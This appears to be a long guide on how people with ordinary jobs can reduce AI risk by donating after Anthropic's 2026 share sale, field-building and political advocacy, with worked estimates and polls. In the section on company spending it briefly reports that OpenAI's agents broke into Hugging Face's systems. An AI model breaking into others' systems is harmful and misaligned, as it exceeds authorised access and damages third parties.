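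Anthropic's owners and staff could give far more. The company went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of charitable money.

| Source | Approximate value | When it could reach charities | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff pledges and the company's matching gifts | $70 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 | Staff may leave it in accounts with no deadline for giving |
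| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable yet | The company hasn't said which causes will benefit |
| Pledges by the seven founders | $112 billion | Partly from spring 2027, the rest by late 2027 | The founders can change their minds |

The first two values use the share price on 23 November, and the third uses the slightly lower price at which the company first sold its shares. All three would be lower if the share price fell.

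Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes many personal ties between Anthropic and effective altruism, which suggests that safety will get a share. One percent of the staff money would be $700 million, more than four times what Coefficient Giving spent on technical AI safety in 2025.

There are good reasons to expect smaller donations from Anthropic's staff. In KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, the historian Benjamin Soskis says that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Funders can also collapse. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX was funding AI safety work, some people left well-paid jobs to start organisations. FTX collapsed within months, and more people were then competing for the amount of money that had been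 available before it started giving. Someone who resigns today because they are sure Anthropic's staff will fund their project next summer is taking the same risk.

### Are there too few people to give the money away?

Grantmakers find projects, check them and recommend them to funders. In May 2026, Coefficient Giving's AI teams were trying to hire more grantmakers. They said dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over the next several years, but that most of this money was held up because there were so few advisers. A Coefficient Giving employee had earlier estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide do serious work evaluating AI safety grants.

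If so, an extra $5,000 in a big fund may go unspent, like the rest. But the claim comes from a job advertisement, and one reader found it hard to believe. He said he could name five organisations, including METR and Apollo, that could each use another $10 million well. He also pointed out that another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, hires people temporarily and distributes millions of dollars within a month or two.

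Coefficient Giving replied that a good organisation can still have a funding gap because it wants money from other donors, because its extra projects fall below Coefficient Giving's standard, or because nobody has had time to look at its latest request. That seems plausible, and it leaves a role for small donors, who can give to a good group they know without waiting for a professional to review its request.

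Anyone who could get a grantmaking job would do far more good in it than by making a small donation. Coefficient Giving expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year. If their choices were 1 percent better than those made without them, the improvement would be worth $300,000, or sixty times the $5,000 gift. Such jobs don't always require long experience. The organisation gave four examples of people it had hired around the end of their studies, though another reader replied that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. The student might reasonably apply, but neither the care worker nor the copywriter should count on getting one of these jobs.

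### What a small gift adds

In *Preparing for a Flush Future*, Anschell (2026) expects earning to give to become less useful as more funding arrives. He suggests that doubling a field's funding might halve the good done by the next dollar. In the worked example, that would reduce the gift's value from 4.2 to 2.1 percent of a staff-year. If funding grew fivefold, the gift would be worth 0.8 percent, and even an expensive attempt to get a job would do more good. New funding would probably also create jobs, which would improve the odds of being hired.

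Anschell works for Coefficient Giving, so he knows the funding first-hand, but his employer also wants more people to work directly on the problems it funds. His rule describes the field as a whole, and some groups will still lack money. Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, wrote in its letter that funding still fell well short of the opportunities across its causes.

Where the gift goes matters a lot. Suppose a large funder has decided that a research group needs $2 million. If a small donor gives the group $5,000, the funder can give $5,000 less and spend the difference on something else. The small donor has then paid for the funder's next project, which may be good but isn't what the donor chose. This won't happen if the funder would never have supported the group.

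Good Ventures has stopped funding several kinds of work, including that of many right-leaning think tanks, many think tanks outside the United States, and organisations linked to the LessWrong community. Coefficient Giving has estimated that the opportunities it recommends to other donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar that Good Ventures spends on AI safety. If that's right, giving $5,000 to one of these opportunities could do as much good as Good Ventures' last $10,000 to $25,000 of AI safety spending.

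Small donors may not find such opportunities, because they don't have Coefficient Giving's staff. Their best chance is probably a small group they already know. If a local campaign spends $20,000 a year, a $5,000 gift increases its budget by a quarter, and a donor who attends its meetings can see how it uses the money. The same donor would learn much less from the annual report of a laboratory on another continent. The donor can also ask the organiser what the group would do without the gift. If somebody else would provide the money, the donor can give elsewhere.

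Groups that criticise AI companies may be another good choice for donors. A commenter on Kaufman (2025), *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, thought Anthropic's sale of shares probably wouldn't help supporters of PauseAI, a movement to halt the development of more powerful AI. Anthropic's staff may prove the commenter wrong, but few people give generously to a campaign to shut down their own employer.

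### Gifts that large funders can't make

Political donations are the clearest case of something a small donor can do that a billion-dollar foundation can't. Good Ventures is a private foundation, and American law doesn't let it pay for election campaigns. The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund* reports that Anthropic has also ruled out using the fund's shares for political contributions or lobbying. Astral Codex Ten adds that some partisan groups and candidates can't accept certain institutional money and need small donors, though in September it had no good list of these groups and candidates.

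The law also limits what rich individuals can give. For the 2025–2026 federal elections, the Federal Election Commission allowed each person to give a candidate up to $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. A software engineer with $50 million in shares could give a candidate for Congress at most $7,000, only $2,000 more than the person in the example gives away each year. Each person could also give up to $5,000 a year to an ordinary political action committee, which collects money for candidates. The commission adjusts the candidate limits for inflation every two years, so they may be different for the next campaign. Only US citizens and permanent residents may give, which rules out the copywriter if they live in Britain.

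These limits make small gifts more valuable, but rich donors can get around them. They can give unlimited amounts to super PACs, which advertise for or against candidates but may not coordinate their spending with the candidates' campaigns. They can also act together. KSL puts Anthropic's staff at 5,300, and if 500 of them each gave $7,000 to the same candidate, the campaign would receive $3.5 million. A small donor helps most by giving to a candidate whom wealthy AI employees haven't noticed, perhaps in a state or local race, where the rules vary.

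In the United States, advocacy groups that are 501(c)(3) charities can do only limited lobbying. Those that are 501(c)(4) organisations can lobby as their main activity, but donors can't deduct their gifts from their taxable income. Anschell says that Anthropic matches its employees' gifts only to 501(c)(3)s, which would leave 501(c)(4)s relatively short of money. When a reader asked for evidence, he cited sources for the size of the match but not for this restriction, so it needs checking.

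Political groups may not stay short of money. Canelakes reports that Anthropic has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. In July, Leicht predicted in *The Flood* that newly rich AI employees would find only a handful of advocacy groups in Washington able to take their money, most of them committed to similar tactics. He worries that too much money from a few visible sources will provoke opponents and frighten politicians away from the subject.

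Leicht's main example is a draft federal law that would have strengthened oversight of advanced AI while overriding many state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a leading safety group, ran advertisements against one of the bill's sponsors. Leicht liked the draft and admits that this affects his view. Anschell recommends the same group's mailing list to people who want to make political donations. Someone who cares about AI safety could follow that recommendation and end up paying for a campaign against a law they would have supported. Before giving, it makes sense to read what a group has said about two or three recent bills.

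### Would the companies have paid anyway?

Some safety work might happen without donors. AI companies have commercial reasons to prevent their models from causing harm, because harm can lead to lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. Some effective altruists have argued that a company will therefore spend money on safety until another dollar would earn more if spent on making models more powerful. If outsiders supply some of the safety work, the company can spend less on it.

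Suppose a company plans to spend $100 million on research to prevent its models from taking harmful actions. Donors then pay for $10 million of the same research and publish the results. The company uses those results, cuts its own safety budget to $90 million, and spends the other $10 million on more powerful models. The total amount of safety work stays the same, and AI development is slightly faster. The same could happen if the donors took jobs doing that research themselves.

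A second version of the argument is that preventing small accidents through safety work could reduce the pressure for laws that would prevent a large one. Visible accidents frighten governments and companies into taking more care, which reduces the number of accidents, and people relax again. In July 2026, for instance, interest in safety rose sharply after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The person who made this argument concluded that more serious accidents would be useful, as long as people could still contain the AI. Hoping for such accidents is dangerous, because the next one may hurt people or be impossible to contain, and governments may respond badly or not at all.

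The argument about company spending is more convincing, but it relies on a simple model rather than measurements. Companies don't adjust their budgets that precisely, and some safety research deals with dangers that aren't yet costing them anything. Even so, if companies cut 60 cents for every dollar that donors spend, the gift in the worked example would add 1.7 percent of a staff-year instead of 4.2 percent. An attempt to get a job doing the same research would lose value in the same proportion, so displacement gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

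It does give a reason to support work that companies won't pay for. The same author recommends campaigning for regulation and developing ways to check whether countries are obeying an AI treaty. Companies might respond by lobbying more, but that would at least cost them money, and the author thinks the public is inclined to distrust the companies. The copywriter could help such a campaign by donating to it or writing for it.

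### How long will the wages last?

The blogger Nottingham argues against earning to give, which a friend had recommended as the default for effective altruists who are neither geniuses nor saints. The friend described someone earning $55,000 to $200,000 a year in a London technology job. Nottingham thinks AI will take over that job in about two to six years, so the person would give less than $100,000 to $300,000 in total. She also expects very rich donors to give vastly more soon. She would rather this person learned to lead people, came to know advanced AI systems well, or prepared in other ways for the upheaval.

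The short time left before a takeoff is a strong reason not to spend years training for a well-paid career, but a much weaker reason not to donate from a current job. A communications job at an AI safety group is also largely desk work and might disappear just as soon. Someone who already earns a wage can donate this month, while getting hired at a safety group may take half a year.

Nottingham's point about rich donors also applies mainly to people who choose a career for its pay. A few very high earners give much of the money, so an ambitious person who earns to give should probably aim for a career that could make them very rich. But the care worker can make a small donation in addition to doing work they would do anyway.

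One reader replied that earning to give and direct work often go together, because people who donate learn about the field and later find jobs in it. That might help the copywriter, who could get to know a group as a donor before offering to write for it. Expecting a job in return would be unwise, since a well-run charity wouldn't offer one in exchange for a $500 donation.

### Give now or save?

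A year before Anthropic sold its shares, Kaufman, who normally gives away half his income, considered drawing on his savings to donate more. He imagined others giving his favourite charity $1 million that year and $10 million the next. An extra $100,000 from him would make up about 9 percent of its budget if he gave it immediately, but 1 percent if he waited a year. Early money can also help a group prepare to use later money well, by hiring a manager or setting up proper accounts.

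The money has arrived sooner than Kaufman could have expected. When he wrote, the median date for the share sale on a prediction market was June 2027, and one commenter thought there was an even chance it would never happen. Most staff still can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring. If Kaufman is right, donors who want to support groups that Anthropic's staff are likely to fund should give in the next few months. His argument is much weaker for groups that those staff probably won't fund.

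The date of takeoff pushes many donors in the same direction. Suppose someone invests $5,000 for five years at 7 percent a year, which turns it into about $7,000. If there is a 30 percent chance that takeoff will by then have made the money useless, its expected value is

0.7 × 7,000 = $4,900,

slightly less than they started with. If the field's funding has also doubled, and each dollar does half as much good, the saved money does as much as about $2,450 would do today. Waiting would then make sense only if five more years of learning helped the donor find a group more than twice as good.

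Saving looks better if takeoff is late and the field stays short of money. If there were no chance of an early takeoff and funding didn't grow, the donor would have $7,000 to give instead of $5,000, and would know more about which groups had done well. If takeoff is also slow, the money might stay useful until takeoff is almost over.

ScienceMon (2025), a biologist with neither the technical skills nor the policy convictions to work on AI safety, raised the question in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* If superintelligence came soon and went badly, ScienceMon would not be alive to help anyone in 2040, and if it went well, nobody would need the help. Both possibilities seemed to favour giving generously to global health now.

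One reply described a third possible future, in which AI makes most human labour worthless but leaves property with its existing owners. Billions of people might then need help, and a donor who had saved and invested could do a great deal for them. The military officer similarly planned to get rich first and give later. Others told him that if such a world were only five or ten years away, preventing the worst outcomes now would be more useful than building a fortune to donate later.

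I think giving now is better for most small donors than saving for a world without wages. Saving makes sense only if AI arrives without catastrophe, property rights survive, and governments fail to support the unemployed. Giving now requires only that some group can use the money well this year. Someone who finds both arguments plausible could give most of their donation money now, invest the rest, and set a date to reconsider.

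Waiting doesn't help in the same way with capped political donations. Each election has its own limit, so someone who gives a candidate nothing in 2028 can't give double in 2030.

A donor should also consider their own financial security, because a gift can't be taken back. The copywriter, who may lose clients within a year or two, could reasonably give 5 percent of this year's income and keep their savings. The student has almost nothing to give yet and can wait until they earn their first proper wage.

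## When is it better to bring other people into the field?

Field-builders look for people who could work on AI risk but aren't doing so yet. This can mean running a fellowship with a large budget or lending a colleague a book. Some funders think field-building does more good than most direct work.

### The multiplier argument

Asya Bergal, who makes grants for field-building (which she calls "capacity-building") at Coefficient Giving, argues in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that recruiting one person could nearly double what you achieve in your lifetime. In her example, you use time that you could have spent on a little direct work to get an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of their career. She adds that this depends on how good your own work would be and how easily you can persuade people as talented as you are.

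For a course or a group, the result depends on four things:

- the number of people reached
- the share who switch, meaning that they actually start working on AI risk
- the share of those who would not have switched anyway
- the delay before they start

Multiplying the first three gives the number of extra workers. Multiplying that by the years left after the delay gives the extra person-years of work.

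Here is an example with illustrative numbers. Someone spends a year running courses that reach 30 people. Of these, 5 percent switch, and half of those would have switched anyway, so the courses add

30 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.75 extra workers.

Four such organisers would add three workers between them. If the recruits start when the year ends, each organiser adds 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 person-years of work with two useful years before an AI takeoff, and 0.75 × 9 = 6.75 with ten.

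| Plan | Person-years with 2 years left | Person-years with 10 years left |
|---|---|---|
| Run courses for one year | 0.75 | 6.75 |
| Do direct work for one year | 1 | 1 |
| Run courses every year | 0.75 | 33.75 |
| Do direct work every year | 2 | 10 |

A year of running courses is more useful than a year of direct work if more than about two years and four months are left before takeoff. For someone who would spend all the remaining time on one or the other, the threshold is about three years and seven months. The figure of 33.75 is probably too high, because it depends on the tenth group of 30 people being as promising as the first, which is unlikely in a small town.

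The table also assumes that the organiser could do direct work as well as a recruit. Someone no AI safety group will hire gives up no direct work by running courses, so even 0.75 person-years is a gain. But a full count would subtract the good the recruits would have done in their old jobs, which may be a lot if one of them was a nurse. And if another organiser would have run the same courses, most of the gain disappears.

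### What people in the field say influenced them

In 2023, Bergal's team surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. The team asked them to name the top four influences on their careers, without suggesting any answers. Bergal reports that 60 percent named a programme or organisation that her team was funding. University groups came first, with 25 percent of respondents, followed by 80,000 Hours with 20 percent and effective altruism conferences with 12 percent. Eleven percent named Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* gives the overall figure as "over 60%" and uses it as evidence that field-building works.

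Bergal acknowledges several weaknesses. Her team found some respondents through the organisations it was trying to evaluate. Respondents who knew a funder was asking may have thought first of the projects it funded. The answers mostly concern influences from 2020 to 2022, when more people came to AI safety through effective altruism than do now.

A more basic problem is that the survey began with people already in the field or close to it. Suppose a student group reaches 1,000 people and ten of them end up working on AI risk. All ten might name the group as a top influence, and the group would get a perfect score even though 99 percent of the people it reached did something else. The survey doesn't show what share of the people reached will switch to working on AI risk. It is also weak evidence about how many would have switched anyway, because people can't easily tell what they would have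 done otherwise.

Bergal also collected individual stories, which she admits she chose selectively. They can't show how often field-building works, but they show that it can be very simple. Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the research organisation Apollo, was in his first week at university when someone handed him a book about superintelligence. Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, thinks it mattered a lot that other Harvard students kept reminding him to apply for things. Giving someone a book or reminding them to apply takes no technical skill, though the students who reminded Wu did know which programmes were worth applying to.

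### What happens to people who take a course

The most useful figures come from BlueDot, which followed up the 342 people it accepted for its 2022 AI alignment course. Only 18 were working on AI safety when they applied. By early 2024, 123 were working on it more or less full-time, an increase of 105. But 85 of the 105 had already said they wanted to enter the field. BlueDot thought most of the other 20 would not be working in it without the course.

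In the model's terms, 31 percent of students switched and about 19 percent of those would not have switched without the course, or 5.8 extra workers for every 100 students. The example above assumed 2.5. At £440 a student, BlueDot spent about £7,500 for each extra worker. These figures are BlueDot's judgements about its own course, though it did compare what people had planned with what they later did.

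BlueDot Impact's more recent claims are harder to interpret. It reports on its *About us* page that it has trained more than 10,000 people, and it advertises that 25 percent of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. According to 80,000 Hours, BlueDot had reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them, about 14 percent, had full-time jobs in AI safety. The 25 percent may be higher because it covers only people who finished a course, or because "impactful" includes jobs in other fields. 80,000 Hours guesses that the courses made each of the 1,000 about 10 percent more likely to join the field, and so credits BlueDot with nearly 100 careers. If that guess is right, BlueDot adds about 1.4 workers for every 100 people it reaches, a quarter of the rate for 2022.

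Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* (January 2024), paid for by the camp's organisers, evaluated a programme in which small teams work on a research project with a mentor. Arb traced 101 participants and found that 21 had published nothing on AI before the camp but had since published something unconnected with their camp project. It then excluded those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, leaving eight people (7.9 percent) who had plausibly changed direction. Arb finally estimated that 5 to 10 percent of participants become researchers because of the camp. A survey gave a much wider range, since the four people who called the camp pivotal were 17 percent of the 24 respondents but only 1.6 percent of all participants. One of the people who credited the camp was a co-founder of Arb.

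None of these studies compared participants with similar people who didn't take part. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) checked 17 training programmes and found that none had published such a comparison, although all of them turn away applicants and keep their scores. Laura Thomas-Walters, a professional programme evaluator who is new to AI safety, suggests comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. Some organisers objected that a few outstanding participants produce most of the benefit, and a study of borderline applicants would miss them. She replied that outstanding people are also the most likely to get into the field without help. Both points are fair, and nobody has the data to say which matters more. Another training programme, ML4Good, published its own assessment after reading her post, but without a comparison group.

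These programmes also choose people who already care about AI risk. A course in a public library would attract fewer of them, so fewer people would switch, but a larger share of those who did would have switched because of the course. Suppose 1 percent switch and 90 percent of those wouldn't have done so otherwise. A year of such courses for 30 people then adds 0.27 workers, which beats a year of direct work only if at least about four years and eight months are left.

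An organiser can collect better evidence than most of the field has by asking everyone on the first evening to write down what they expect to be doing in a year, then asking them a year later what they are doing.

### Field-building without technical or managerial skills

Bergal wants more people to found field-building organisations or join them early. She thinks many of the people the larger safety organisations are now hiring could do this. Her advice isn't meant for the student, the care worker or the copywriter, and paid field-building jobs are nearly as demanding. But field-building also includes smaller tasks that someone can do in a few hours a week.

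| Task | What it involves | What you need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating a discussion course | Leading a small group through set readings and making sure everyone speaks | The readings and the main objections to them, so take the course first |
| Hosting a local group | Finding a free room, choosing a topic and turning up every month | The basics of AI risk, and who nearby knows more |
| Welcoming newcomers | Talking to people after meetings, following up and introducing them to others | Which courses, groups and employers exist, and the real odds of getting a job |
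| Translating | Checking a machine translation of an introduction and choosing consistent terms | Both languages, and what the technical terms mean |
| Writing introductions | Explaining the risk to one particular audience | The arguments, the best replies to them, and how that audience lives and works |

Facilitating is probably the best place to start, because somebody else has already written the course. A future facilitator can learn the material by taking BlueDot's courses, which are free and take 25 to 40 hours. Getting a group to lead may take longer. BlueDot struggled to find enough good facilitators in 2022, but it later moved to regular ones who lead five to ten courses each, and candidates must lead a practice discussion first. 80,000 Hours says that BlueDot and the research training programme SPAR sometimes have openings, and suggests asking other programmes even if they haven't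 advertised any.

A few evenings of this can be a better use of time than a year of running courses. Suppose the copywriter leads a group of eight for two months, which takes about 40 hours. At the rates in the first example, the group produces 0.2 extra workers. If the organisers had a four in five chance of finding an equally good facilitator, the copywriter adds 0.04 of a worker. If recruits need nine months after the course to find work, that is worth about 80 hours of full-time work with two years left, and about 650 with ten. This estimate gives the facilitator too much credit, since the people who wrote the course and found the students deserve some of it, but the benefit could be a good deal smaller and still exceed the 40 hours spent.

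A local group is harder for someone who has never organised anything. 80,000 Hours says that a group can start with one casual dinner, but that university groups easily fall apart without strong organisers. It makes sense to share the job with one other person and promise three meetings instead of a permanent group. The student has the most help available. Pathfinder, a Kairos programme, funds university groups and pairs their organisers with mentors, and it has grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100.

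The care worker may be best at welcoming people. Someone who wins the trust of frightened residents can probably notice when a newcomer has said nothing all evening and find out why. They only need to know who can answer the technical questions they can't.

Translation used to be an obvious gap for volunteers to fill, but AI can now produce a good first draft in seconds. A volunteer adds most by catching mistakes that are easy to miss because the draft reads well. In Spanish, for instance, *seguridad* means both "safety" and "security", so a reader could think an article on AI safety is about hackers. Before starting, the volunteer should ask a local group whether anyone will use the translation.

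Writing suits the copywriter, but Bergal warns that a few books, blogs and videos get most of the attention and that most creators should expect a small audience. She thinks programmes and events can change careers without being exceptionally good, which makes them a safer choice for more people. A writer is more likely to find readers by writing something that an existing course or group has asked for.

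### Will the recruits find jobs?

A course can inspire people to look for jobs that don't exist. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people who hire or place staff. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. One applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. The training programme SPAR also had far more applicants than places. It received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people.

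The example counts only people who start working on AI risk, but it doesn't subtract the time lost by those who never find a job. Suppose ten of the 30 students look for work and 1.5 find it. If each of the other 8.5 spends 86 hours on the three-month test described earlier, they lose about 730 hours in total, or 40 percent of a working year.

Even a successful recruit may add little. Thomas-Walters notes that the field grows only if the person would not have entered it otherwise and nobody equally good would have filled the job. If recruits are on average 20 percent better than the next candidate, the 6.75 person-years fall to 1.35. The same adjustment reduces the organiser's own direct work from 1 person-year to 0.2, so running courses is still better than direct work over ten years. But both then compare less well with a donation or a useful job in another field.

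Field-builders reply that jobs still stay empty for months because suitable generalists are scarce. That is a reason to look for particular people instead of recruiting as many as possible. A 50-year-old copywriter may know a finance director or a retired civil servant whom no student group would meet. Such people won't find it easy to move into the field either. The 18 professionals had an average of 15 years' experience, and 13 of them called this the most complicated career change they had made. An organiser should tell newcomers this at the start, and mention that they can help without changing jobs.

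### Can a bad introduction do harm?

Someone who explains AI risk badly may put off a person who would have been good at reducing it. 80,000 Hours thinks the most capable people may be the easiest to discourage, because they have high standards and many other options. It also thinks that few people give up on the subject after one bad impression, and that even a mediocre introduction often makes people curious. But it acknowledges that this view comes mostly from talking to people who stayed, since those who never get involved are hard to survey.

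The harm can matter even if it is rare. If the courses in the first example put off 1 percent of students who would otherwise have joined the field, they would add 0.45 workers instead of 0.75. If they put off 2.5 percent, they would add none.

A beginner can reduce this risk by using an established course, admitting what they don't know and including at least one reading by a serious critic. Inviting someone with more experience to the hardest session also helps. It is riskier to improvise a talk for engineers than to discuss an article with friends who can see that the host is learning too.

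A worse possibility, according to Bergal, is that field-building can give influence to people who then do damage, such as Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. She still thinks the movement has done much more good than harm, but doesn't set out her evidence. A local host is unlikely to help someone who goes on to do as much damage as Bankman-Fried, but they can still decline to recommend anyone they don't trust.

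### Does a bigger field help AI companies?

Some critics think field-building has made AI more dangerous. They argue that the movement to reduce AI risk helped bring about DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it still trains people that such companies hire. One reply is that without it, the world would face the same dangers with less warning and fewer people prepared for them. Neither side can show how quickly AI would have developed without the movement.

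There is some evidence about where new recruits go. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* gives a preliminary estimate that around 80 percent of more than 600 former fellows still work in AI safety. Clay has also estimated that about 30 of them, or 4.5 percent, work at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. Ryan Kidd, who directs the research fellowship MATS, says that for every former fellow employed to make AI more powerful, about eight work on safety.

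Defenders of field-building add that safety is a much smaller field, so each recruit matters more there. Suppose 10,000 people work on making AI more powerful and 1,000 on making it safer, and a programme adds 500 to each group. The first group grows by 5 percent and the second by 50 percent, so the ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1.

That argument fails if safety work itself lets companies go faster. A commenter on Kairos's announcement of a $50 million grant asked what happens if AI progress needs one safety researcher for every nine people improving the models. Plenty of people already want the jobs improving models because they pay well, so a company may be short of safety researchers, and training more of them would let it advance faster. Nobody knows whether companies are in this position, but the worry applies much less to recruits who go into campaigning, journalism or government. The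 three people can most easily recruit for those areas, since they would struggle to train a machine learning researcher.

### Will the recruits be ready in time?

A delay before recruits start work matters much more if there are two years left than if there are ten. In the first example, if recruits need another nine months to find work after the year of courses, the total falls from 6.75 to 6.2 person-years with ten years left, and from 0.75 to 0.19 with two.

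Kairos used to estimate that its most promising participants needed one to three years to start having an impact. It now estimates five to nine months, mainly because participants feel more urgency. But the estimate covers only roughly the top tenth of people in one programme and the top third in another, so a typical member of a library discussion group will take longer. Some participants also move faster because they drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs. They will have given up a lot if takeoff doesn't come until 2045, and a host who isn't sharing that risk should be slow to encourage it.

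One reader of Bergal's post guessed that half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability, and he would already put less effort into reaching beginners. He agreed that this applies much less to policy and communications. Another reader asked whether short timelines were a reason to prefer direct work. Someone replied that many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved, but that short timelines somewhat weaken the case for reaching school pupils.

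Somebody who expects a takeoff within two years should therefore look for people who need almost no training. If the copywriter has an old friend who drafts speeches for a minister, talking to that friend about the field over a long lunch could achieve more than taking evening classes for a year.

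## What can someone do while keeping an ordinary job?

Most people who worry about AI risk will never work on it full-time, but they can still vote, argue and complain. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, lists projects for them in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (80,000 Hours, 25 November 2026). He argues that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already want AI developed more carefully, but don't yet consider the issue extremely important. If they did, and politicians knew it, he thinks governments would be much more likely to act. So an ordinary citizen can help most by raising AI's *salience*, the pollsters' term for how much priority people give an issue.

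Politicians have reason to respond to an issue's salience, meaning how much it affects people's votes, as well as to public opinion. Suppose a district has 200,000 voters, of whom 128,000 (64 percent) think AI is moving too fast and 16,000 (8 percent) think it is moving too slowly. If 1 percent of the larger group would change their vote over AI, a politician who ignores that group loses 1,280 votes. If 10 percent of the smaller group would, perhaps because they work for AI companies or invest in them, a politician who ignores them loses 1,600 votes, so the politician does better by siding with the minority. If the share of the larger group who would change their vote rises from 1 to 2 percent, a politician who ignores them loses 2,560 votes and should change sides, even though nobody has changed their opinion of AI.

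Wiblin doesn't share Hobbhahn's view that most people are powerless, but thinks each person has only a modest effect. A small chance of affecting something very large can be worth some effort, though. Suppose 100,000 people spend 20 hours each and together raise the chance of a strong law by 2 percentage points. Each person's share of that increase is 1 in 5 million. If the law would cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 1 percentage point, each person would save about 16 lives on average (8.2 billion × 0.01 ÷ 5 million). Every input is a guess, and the result would be negative if the campaign made a good law less likely, so the evidence on what campaigning achieves matters more than this arithmetic.

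### What people want and how much they care

Wiblin is right about opinion in the United States. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

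This majority already existed in July 2023, when 72 percent of voters preferred to slow AI down and 8 percent to speed it up, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). The think tank behind that poll favours caution, but news organisations have since found similar majorities. Politicians have had more than three years to notice what voters think, but Congress still hasn't passed a strong law on advanced AI.

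It is less clear what voters would give up for a slowdown. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll in which voters had to choose between careful development and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development and two in ten chose rapid progress. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September poll in which most Americans wanted AI to slow down, but most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Very few wanted to stop AI completely. A politician could cite either poll to support quite different laws.

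Voters give AI middling priority. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reported that 44 percent of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, which ranked it 11th of 16 issues, far behind the economy at 84 percent. Respondents could call every issue very important, so the 44 percent may overstate how many would change their vote over AI. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, thezvi reports that the pollster David Shor ranked AI 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime.

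Shor also found that in the week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone, AI's salience rose as much as it had in the whole previous year. Wiblin thinks that Coxon's resignation and the hacking of Hugging Face did more than anything else to build support in Congress. This suggests that shocking events raise salience much faster than conversations do, which is a problem for his list. Conversations may still affect what people do after a shock, because someone who already understands the problem can tell alarmed friends what to ask for.

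### What each action involves

The hours below are rough guesses for the first year.

| Action | Hours | How it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to friends, relatives and colleagues | 10 | They hear about the risk from somebody they trust |
| Contacting representatives | 10 | Politicians learn that voters care and what they want |
| Posting publicly | 25 | Journalists and officials see what ordinary people think |
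| Joining a campaign or a march | 5 to 50 | A crowd attracts press coverage and new members |
| Volunteering for a candidate | 15 or more | More of the candidate's supporters vote |
| Raising AI in a union, profession or faith group | 20 | An existing group can bargain, sue or lobby together |

Wiblin suggests choosing one action and starting that week.

### Talking and posting

People judge which worries are reasonable partly by listening to people they trust. Wiblin therefore recommends telling friends and colleagues candidly about your concerns, explaining how your own thinking changed, and sending something to read or watch to anyone who is starting to worry. This needs no expertise, and the care worker may be better at it than most researchers. (They should keep it to colleagues and friends. Frightened residents can't easily walk away.)

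Some experiments support this kind of conversation. *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) tested door-to-door conversations of about ten minutes in Miami. Canvassers encouraged people to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. Prejudice against transgender people fell, and the effect lasted at least three months. But the canvassers were trained, and they were trying to change an attitude. Most people already agree that AI is moving too fast, so a conversation about it has to make them care more, which may be harder or easier.

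The evidence for posting on social media is weaker. Wiblin says that somebody is paying for bots to flood X with posts against regulation, and that whoever pays must think this influences officials and journalists. He doesn't know who is responsible, and people often spend money on propaganda that fails. His advice still makes some sense, because ordinary people can show what the public thinks in a way that a few thousand AI safety professionals can't. He also suggests correcting common mistakes under posts that are already getting attention, so that people without followers can still be read. The copywriter could do this well in half an hour a week. A reply to a local politician's post is more likely to reach someone with influence than an argument with a stranger.

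### Contacting a representative

Wiblin writes that in surveys of US congressional staff, over 90 percent say a visit or a personalised email from a constituent would help to sway an undecided member. He doesn't name the surveys, but the figures match those in *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (2017), a report by the Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that advises congressional offices. The foundation asked staff how much influence different kinds of contact would have on a member who had not reached a firm decision. 94 percent answered "some" or "a lot" for a visit, and 92 percent did for a personalised email.

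These figures measure what staff say, not how members vote. Staff have good reason to say their boss listens to voters, and "some" influence may be very little. The question also leaves out members who have already decided, and the foundation asked it before anyone could use AI to write a personal-sounding email in seconds.

In a more direct test, Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole randomly chose which Michigan state legislators would receive calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill (*Call Your Legislator*, 2015). The calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill, which is about one extra vote for every ten legislators called. Bergan had earlier found that emails about a smoking ban influenced votes in New Hampshire's legislature.

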